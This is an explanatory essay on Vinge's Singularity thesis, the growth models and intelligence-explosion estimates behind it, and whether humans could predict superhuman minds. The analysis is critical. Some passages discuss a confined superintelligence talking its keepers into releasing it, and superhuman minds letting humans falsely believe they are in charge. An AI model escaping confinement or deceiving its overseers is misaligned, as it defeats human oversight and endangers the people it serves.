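# Would a technological Singularity displace humanity and make the future unknowable?

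## What the claim says and where it came from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates minds greater than human, and those minds then drive further change. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also held that nobody living before the Singularity could foresee what would follow it.

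There are two separate claims here, that the future would be unknowable and that humans would lose their dominance, meaning the largest say over what happens on Earth, including to other species. Vinge tended to state them together. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he described the event as the end of the human era, then explained the word "singularity" by saying that everything after the event is unknowable. But the claims rest on different grounds, and either could be true while the other is false.

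### The word and its history

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes from a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, which Ulam recalled in a 1958 tribute to von Neumann. They discussed how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the passage.

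In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it is undefined, and its values grow without limit as x approaches 0. Ulam's phrase applies this idea to history. The passage doesn't mention intelligent machines, and Vinge later remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technological progress that had become very fast.

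The British statistician I. J. Good brought intelligent machines into the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in which more capable minds design still more capable ones and human intelligence falls far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

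The definition implies that the machine is a better designer than any human engineer, but not that it can design something better than itself or that each generation will arrive sooner than the one before. For that, the difficulty of the next improvement must not grow faster than the ability of the machines working on it, and the definition doesn't establish whether it would. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

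Vinge combined Good's proposed cause with von Neumann's term. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a 2001 *Locus* interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry on *Singularity*. In January 1983 he published a short column in *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In it, he compares the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and writes that the world will pass far beyond our understanding. Part of his evidence came from writing science fiction. He argued that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

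In the *Locus* interview, Vinge also explained why he and von Neumann each expected an unknowable situation. Von Neumann thought technology would grow too advanced, while Vinge thought it would create something smarter than a human, so that the creative impulse behind further change would no longer come from us.

In the slides for a conference lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. He never meant that some quantity must become infinite, though the word "Singularity" has misled some readers into expecting this. He compared the Singularity with the printing press, agriculture, fire and the beginning of life, and thought the closest match was perhaps the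 rise of humankind within the animal kingdom.

### The argument of the 1993 paper

The paper starts with four ways that superhuman minds might arise. Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent. A large network might do so together with its users. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Any one of these routes would be enough, and Vinge gave their number as a reason for confidence. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an artificial mind, and he proposed several projects for it. The routes are less independent than they look, because all except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware. Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement in hardware over the previous decades, and said he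 would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argues by comparison with evolution that progress would speed up once such minds exist. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variations in the real world. People can model the world in their heads and try out a plan before acting on it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. Vinge also saw no reason why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent minds, at shorter and shorter intervals. This is the feedback loop Good described, and Vinge uses the comparison with animals to suggest how large its effect could be.

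Vinge then turns to unknowability, calling the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He writes that he can offer only analogies for what would happen a month or a day after it, and he again uses the rise of humankind.

Vinge raised the displacement of humanity as a criticism of Good. He thought Good had described the runaway in machine intelligence correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good had written of the ultraintelligent machine as an invention that people would use. Vinge replied that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

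He then considered how people might avoid this. Governments could forbid the research, but every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Engineers could confine the new mind and examine its results from outside, as Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, had suggested. Vinge responded by asking readers to imagine being confined to their houses by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, they would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Designers could also build rules of conduct into the mind, but rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous design.

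None of these replies is a proof. The two that appeal to competition assume that rivals cannot agree on a limit and verify that the others keep to it. The story of the house assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, which is natural for a human but an open question for a designed mind.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if philosophical arguments against machine minds are sound, then hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. Twelve years later he still called the Singularity far from certain, but considered it the most likely future without a catastrophe. He distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end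 people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. In 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, declared that the Singularity had begun.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the house has an ordinary human mind that runs fast. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, though it is weak only by comparison. If the mind runs a million times faster than normal, one minute outside gives the prisoner almost two years to think. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, after living through tens of thousands of years.

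Strong superhumanity means a mind that is better in kind. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, so he used a dog's mind as an example. He asked whether running it at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight, and he clearly expected the answer to be no. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, so the obstacle is in how the mind is built. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured a fast human, and that thinking about strong superhumanity would lead to better guesses about the world after the Singularity. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, that they could copy and merge parts of themselves, and that a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

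If Vinge is right about the house, a fast human-like mind could already escape its keepers, so the case for displacement does not require strong superhumanity, but the case for unknowability depends heavily on it. A fast human-like mind would still reason as humans do, so a person with enough time could follow its reasoning step by step. A dog, by contrast, cannot follow a geometrical proof however long it has. The dog example supports unknowability only if strongly superhuman minds are to humans roughly as humans are to dogs, which is an assumption.

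### Four claims under one name

The word soon gathered other meanings. Sandberg counted nine in the literature, among them accelerating growth, a shift to a new form of organisation, and even the moment at which growth begins to slow down, and he noted that Vinge's own paper used several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already picked out the three main ones in 1998, in a comment he wrote for a debate on Vinge's idea that Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, organised and introduced. Bostrom's three, with displacement added as a fourth, are:

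- Verticality: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: there comes to be a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.
- Unpredictability: beyond a certain date we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from the laws of physics.
- Displacement: humans lose their dominance, whether or not they also die out.

Bostrom pointed out how much unpredictability claims. Ignorance about a distant period is ordinary; unpredictability adds that nobody could cure the ignorance beforehand.

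In his reply, Vinge treated verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much milder than saying we can predict nothing. Vinge said that his intuition still supported the stronger version, but that he had no decisive argument for it. The two points also don't mention displacement. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the mailing list where the debate continued (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*), Vinge wrote that they did not specify the form of the post-human environment at all.

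Some of the four claims could be true while others are false. A billion artificial researchers, each about as able as a good human engineer and no faster, might advance technology extremely quickly without any superintelligence. A single machine could surpass everyone, yet progress could stay near its old pace if each new discovery still had to wait for slow experiments and new factories. The future can also be unpredictable without superintelligence. A scholar in 1500 could not have forecast the world of 1900, although only human minds had been at work in between. And a nuclear war could end human dominance without any new kind of mind.

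A Singularity could displace humanity without making the future unknowable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence with one fixed and known aim, such as producing as much of some material as possible, and it succeeds at the expense of everything else. An observer who knew the aim could have predicted the broad outcome, which is a great deal of the material and no people. For the reverse case, suppose superintelligent systems reliably carry out what people decide, and people use them to transform science, art, medicine and family life over and over. Humans would thrive and remain in charge, but nobody could have described the result in advance.

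The two claims are in some tension. The claim that the human era will end is a forecast about what follows the Singularity, so someone who thinks such forecasts are impossible cannot justify making it, or its opposite. Vinge's paper avoids contradiction only if unknowability is a matter of degree, so that we can predict the broad outline (who is in charge) but not the details. His favourite analogy obscures this problem because it supports both claims. Other animals could not have foreseen human civilisation, and they also lost their position to it.

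Whether the future is unknowable also depends on the observer. In another message that Hanson passed on, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see something more like a horizon, which recedes as one travels. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish.

### What could happen to humans

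The most extreme outcome is extinction. Vinge's earlier novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) centres on what looks much like it. Some people spend an interval cut off from time inside devices called bobbles and come out to find the Earth empty. According to the Long Now Foundation's plot summary, the survivors work out that before everyone disappeared, innovations that used to take years were arriving in months and then days, until the record stopped. In the afterword, however, Vinge wrote that a clean vanishing of the human race seemed very unlikely. The 1993 paper calls physical extinction "one possibility" and adds that it may not be the scariest.

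Humans might also survive without being in control. Vinge used the ways people treat animals as a guide to how this might go. Pets, farm animals and wild birds in a city all live under human dominance, but on very different terms. He was most disturbed by the thought of human-like minds serving as components in larger systems, with a single-minded dedication that we would regard as a mental illness. Such creatures might be the nearest thing to humans left in that world. In 1998 he granted a kinder possibility, that humans and superhumans might coexist in the same area.

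A third fate is transformation. In 1993, the best outcome Vinge could think to ask for was that humans become their own successors. Whether this counts as displacement depends on who "we" are. Posthumans, beings whose abilities far exceed ours, would replace unmodified humans, whose minds technology has not extended beyond the present human range, as the dominant beings. Some posthumans might remember having been human, but Vinge doubted how much that memory would be worth. He wrote that a mind that lives long enough must keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could still have for the person it began as.

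Lastly, humans might stay in control. Good described this future in his condition that the machine be docile, and Drexler meant to secure it by confining the machines. Vinge called the version in which machines have built-in rules a wonderful dream, but he did not believe in it.

More than one of these could happen at once, to different people. In Vinge's best case, some humans transform themselves and others choose to remain as they are. He hoped that the more capable minds would treat the unchanged humans kindly, and might even let them believe they were the masters of "godlike slaves". These humans would give orders and see them obeyed, which might feel exactly like being in control. They would learn otherwise only if they asked for something the slaves were unwilling to do.

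## Growth that reaches infinity in finite time

Some equations for growth reach infinity on a definite date, though Vinge did not expect any quantity to become infinite at the Singularity. Such a date can look like both a forecast of the Singularity and a limit on what anyone can know about the time after it.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size, so that dx/dt = k·x. Its percentage growth rate and doubling time are then constant. At k = 0.05, or 5 per cent a year, x doubles about every 14 years. It eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite on every date. A graph of x seems to bend upwards at some date, but that date depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

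Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = k·x^(1+e), where e is a positive constant (here it is not the base of natural logarithms). The percentage growth rate is now k·x^e, which rises as x rises. If x starts at x0, the solution is

x(t) = x0 / (1 − e·k·x0^e·t)^(1/e)

The expression in brackets falls to zero at t* = 1/(e·k·x0^e), and x grows without limit as that date approaches. With k = 0.05, e = 0.5 and x0 = 1, t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.05 × 1), or 40 years. Both kinds of growth start at 5 per cent a year, but they soon separate:

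| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 39 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 7.4 | no value |

The first hyperbolic doubling takes 11.7 years, the next 8.3 and the one after that 5.9. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 40 years because each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example dA/dt = A·log(A). The growth rate of A keeps rising, but slowly enough that A is finite at every point in time.

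### A series of shrinking doubling times

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applied this kind of growth to computers in his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. Engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose computers as able as those engineers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 4 years. This is hyperbolic growth with e = 1 and k = 1/4. Ord credits a similar model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

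The economist Robin Hanson called Yudkowsky's argument the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive economic growth, but he disputed it in one of the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace of improvement in computers. If all of humanity's thinking counted, computers should have improved as the population grew over the centuries, and their doubling time should have fallen to match the tripling of the population since 1930. If only hardware researchers' thinking counted, doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, which he thought nobody would expect. He also doubted that crowds of people working on computers in 1700 would have made much difference.

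Hanson's evidence is about adding more researchers, but Yudkowsky was describing computers that do research faster. A thousand people working at once duplicate one another's work, which one person with a thousand times as long would not do, so the evidence may understate the effect of speed. But fast thinkers would still have to wait for factories and experiments. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the series as an illustration, not a technical argument, and agreed that nothing justified continuing it for ever. He kept the weaker claim that once technology improves the minds that make it, progress no longer has to follow the course it took with human minds.

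Ord shows that the infinity depends on the length of each round, which he calls the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can reach infinity by a given date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many rounds before it. Suppose no round in Yudkowsky's series can take less than a month. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 64 times faster. Their speed then doubles every month, and by the end of the fifth year they are about 260,000 times faster than at the start. A minimum generation time therefore removes the infinity, but people would still find the growth very hard to keep up with.

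### The doomsday equation of 1960

The best-known infinity of this kind concerned people. In the journal *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois proposed the opposite for humans. People can communicate, so they can form coalitions until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population might then grow at a higher rate. The fitted equation for the population N in year t was

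N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. In the notation used above, e is about 1.01, so this is almost the same curve as Yudkowsky's series. The table sets its values beside rounded United Nations estimates, in billions:

| Year | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

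For the start of 2026 the equation gives 205 billion, and for the day before doomsday about 62 trillion.

Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe this and was using the equation to get attention. Still, the equation predicted population well for decades. A list kept by Umpleby includes a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it began to fall behind in about 1993.

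The trend had broken well before that. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). The equation implies only 1.7 per cent for that year, but 3 per cent for 1994, a rate the world has never reached. The fast growth of the 1960s had put the population ahead of the equation's totals, so anyone who compared only the totals would have missed the slowdown for about twenty years.

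Population growth slowed because families became smaller. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, explains that better medicine, hygiene and food production had driven the growth by keeping more children alive. Once most children survived, and as contraception and city life spread, parents chose to have fewer. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and they proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to do it. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half without one. The United Nations now projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

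The authors gave their date a margin of error of 5.5 years. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure only how closely the data fix the curve, and assume that the curve will continue to hold. The paper itself contained a warning that it might not, since the equation, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, several times any estimate of the age of the universe.

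The equation gave no population figure for 13 November 2026, when the world had about 8.3 billion people. Because it reached infinity on that date, it had to fail by then. People could not predict from the infinity when the equation would fail or what would happen instead, but they could find out about both by studying birth rates. A mathematical singularity therefore limits what we can predict from one equation, and does not support Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable.

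In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found the same faster-than-exponential growth in world population and output. In a passage that Roodman quotes, they wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Some change must come before the date when the trend would reach infinity, because the trend cannot continue that far. But the mathematics doesn't imply that the change will be sudden or strange. In this case, the change was that parents had about two children instead of five.

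### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His figures run from 10,000 BCE, when he roughly estimated output at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. His model lets growth speed up as output rises and adds random shocks for events such as the Black Death. Starting from 2019, modeled output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. The May 2026 version of his full paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, has the same median.

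The acceleration comes from investment in technology. In Roodman's simplest example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each stock grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

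In the fitted model, the chance that the explosion never comes is about 1 in 10^69. Like von Foerster's margin of error, this estimate is valid only if the equation keeps holding, and it may not. All four of Roodman's data points since 1990 show slower growth than the model predicts from earlier history. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He does not expect infinite growth, but takes the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than steady growth of 2 or 3 per cent makes it look.

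Falling birth rates plausibly explain the slowdown, and they also explain why the world avoided von Foerster's doomsday. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that faster-than-exponential growth requires greater output to produce more people, who then have more ideas. Richer societies now have fewer children, so greater output no longer leads to more people. AI could restore the link between output and ideas if greater output paid for more computers and those computers did the work of researchers.

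### Returns to AI research

Recent work asks whether this could happen inside AI research alone, with no new computers. It usually starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The positive number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is fixed, growth slows.

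Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. As Ord shows, the right-hand side is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the hyperbolic equation with e = λ − β, so growth reaches infinity in finite time only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last.

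Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made a new estimate and compared it with theirs and with those of Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
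|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | AI models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |

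Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives roughly even odds that AI-driven software research would keep accelerating. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the evidence as inconclusive.

Tadepalli calculated an r of 1.07 from two growth rates. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4. If the first factor were slightly lower or the second slightly higher, r would be below 1.

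Tadepalli adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do must also grow fast enough. Greater efficiency increases the number of AI workers, but if some tasks still need humans, those tasks eventually limit overall progress. More capability cannot make up for too little efficiency, because it only spreads the same computers over more tasks. The returns on capability are estimated at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the range extends below 1. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development.

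*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that researchers have only very imperfect data on both the effort put into AI software and the resulting progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data and from a few changes that help more as companies train larger models. If so, part of that progress depended on growing computing power, and AI researchers with a fixed amount could not count on repeating it.

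### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. He thinks the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He uses the doomsday equation as an example of what happens when people project rapid growth forward.

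He gives four more reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find. By 2014, doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process, so if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it will never run more than ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, and transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains.

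Thorstad then examines two defences. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was not so far above the average person in intelligence, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that it is not evidence about later rounds of improvement. Nick Bostrom assumed that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He cited the steady doubling of computer capacity, which he said took roughly constant effort, but the effort was not constant.

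The returns research is a partial reply, because it already includes the growing difficulty of ideas, as β, when estimating whether growth in researchers can outweigh it. In Thorstad's own chip example, effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold, even though each doubling of capacity took more effort than the last. Rising difficulty is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion in hardware, though the example doesn't show that one was possible, since chips need factories as well as ideas.

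His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Tadepalli models the tasks that still need humans but leaves out the computing power that researchers need to train models and run experiments, and a shortage of either people or computing power could stop the acceleration. Both sides accept that growth has physical limits. Ord expects hyperbolic growth to level off if it ever starts, but thinks it could cover many orders of magnitude first.

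Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially. One candidate now comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. By METR's figures, which Tadepalli uses, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But more than half of this growth probably came from more computing power. A steady doubling time is also only exponential growth, and an explosion requires faster growth.

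Even a firm finding that r is above 1 would not establish the claim that Thorstad denies. AI progress might accelerate for a few years and then reach a limit long before machines surpassed people as far as people surpass mice. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because r measures efficiency. The number of AI researchers would grow rapidly, but they would be about as able as the ones who started it. The case for unknowability requires them to go on to design a mind that is better in kind, and whether they could depends on returns that nobody has yet measured.

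## Whether a less intelligent mind can predict a more intelligent one

Vinge thought that if someone built a mind better in kind than a human one, nobody could foresee the future, because that mind would make most of the important decisions and people could not foresee those. His claim therefore depends on the more general question of how much a less intelligent mind can know about a more intelligent one.

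### The goldfish argument

Vinge met this problem early, as a fiction writer. After writing a story about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, he wanted to write one about the first amplified human. When he tried something of the kind, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, quotes the letter. Authors can make a character more knowledgeable than they are by looking things up, or quicker by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once, but the character's ideas still have to come from the author.

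Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, recorded the strongest form of Vinge's claim, that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity. Vinge usually supported it by comparing humans with animals. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, published after his death, he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon. Written out in full, the argument is:

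1. Strongly superhuman minds would differ from humans about as much as humans differ from goldfish.
2. Goldfish cannot model what humans do.
3. Goldfish fail because the gap is so large, so any mind that far below another would fail too.
4. Therefore humans could not model strongly superhuman minds.

Vinge's argument needs the third premise, which he left unstated. If goldfish fail because they lack some ability that humans have, their failure is little evidence of whether humans could predict a more intelligent mind.

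Nobody has measured the gap in the first premise. Vinge argued for it on the grounds that strongly superhuman minds could copy, merge and resize themselves. Most human ideas about persons assume that each body has one mind, separate from all others. If a mind signs a contract and then splits into a thousand copies, it is unclear which of them are bound by it. It is also unclear how many votes the copies should get in an election if they merge again the next day. In the 1993 paper, Vinge concluded that the new era would not fit our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume isolated, unchanging minds with slow links between them. He thought some kind of ethics would still apply, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of their connection.

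Vinge returned to this in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies in the 1998 debate as "one possible flavor of unknowability". The essay compared the new minds to bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria exchange genes across many types, so even the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions. Corporations constantly change size, and the knowledge of a failed one can live on in others. Vinge imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Parts of it would join into one very large mind to work on a hard problem, then split into smaller minds when that became more efficient.

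The comparison weakens his argument, though, because people understand corporations fairly well, as Damien Sullivan pointed out in one of the mailing-list posts by Finney and colleagues. Silicon Valley companies rise, dissolve and recombine, and no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so Sullivan thinks beings that achieve more than any one mind can grasp already exist. An airline can still predict that Boeing will try to sell it aircraft. Minds that merge and divide would upset our ideas about who is responsible, who has died and who counts, but their behaviour might still be predictable.

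### Objections in the 1998 debate

Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998. The most frequent criticism was of Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He was used to a different objection, doubt that a machine could ever equal a human mind.

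Hanson argued that goldfish can't understand humans because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because the gap in intelligence is too large. They presumably don't understand other goldfish either. Humans crossed a threshold when they acquired general language, which lets them describe and reason about almost anything, including minds unlike their own. Hanson added that the sciences of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between narrow and general systems. A slow general-purpose computer, for example, can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time.

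The disagreement is then about whether there is another threshold above language. *We need a better word than "Singularity"* suggests that language was a singularity in Vinge's sense, since human ancestors without speech could not have understood poetry however long someone spent explaining it. Hanson could agree and say that this was the threshold that mattered. The theory of computation supports him to the extent that it rules out reasoning whose steps a person with pencil and paper could never carry out. But carrying out the steps might take far longer than a human life, and a person could do it without understanding them. A clerk could do all the arithmetic by which a computer translates a Chinese sentence and learn nothing about what the sentence means.

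Hanson's partial answer was that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but humanity as a whole has no such limit. Groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. He also mentioned how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious attention. That example shows how flexible human thought is, but people invented quantum computers, so they can't be an example of something humans could not have thought of.

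He also doubted that minds can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses an oddity in such scales. The futurist Ray Kurzweil ranks "narrow" AI below humans even when it outperforms them at its task, because it can do only one task or a few. A chess program is far above us in one respect and far below us in most others. If intelligence has many dimensions, the phrase "as far above us as we are above goldfish" has no exact meaning, and people might predict some parts of a mind's behaviour well and others badly. This does not rule out a mind that is far ahead of ours on every dimension.

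The programmer Hal Finney questioned whether lower animals fail to predict us. He granted that insects probably don't understand anything, but noted that they behave as though they had a model of the world that includes humans. A butterfly flies away from large animals, which helps it escape the humans who try to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived around people. At the level of detail that matters to an insect, its predictions about people are reasonably good. Finney argued that humans might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

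This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be known, but it offers limited comfort. A butterfly's habits protect it from a hand or a net, but not from a farmer who ploughs or sprays its meadow, which kills far more butterflies than collectors do. The insects that live well alongside people got their habits through natural selection, as generations that behaved differently died. Humans meeting a superintelligence for the first time would have no such history, so their simple conclusions could be right about every danger they had thought of and still miss the most serious one.

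Bostrom objected that if people believed they could know nothing about the time after the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did. This doesn't show that the belief is false, but anyone who plans for the Singularity must reject that belief in practice. Vinge did plan for it. In 1993 he recommended research projects that he hoped would lead to a better outcome, and in 1998 he wrote that if the change came slowly, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

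Bostrom also distinguished between imagining posthumans' experiences and predicting their behaviour, which the goldfish argument treats as the same problem. Even if we knew that a future civilisation had filled the universe with pleasure, we might be unable to imagine how that pleasure felt. Posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in that sense as we are to goldfish, but this would not stop us from predicting much of what they did. Bostrom went on to offer several such predictions.

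### What Vinge kept

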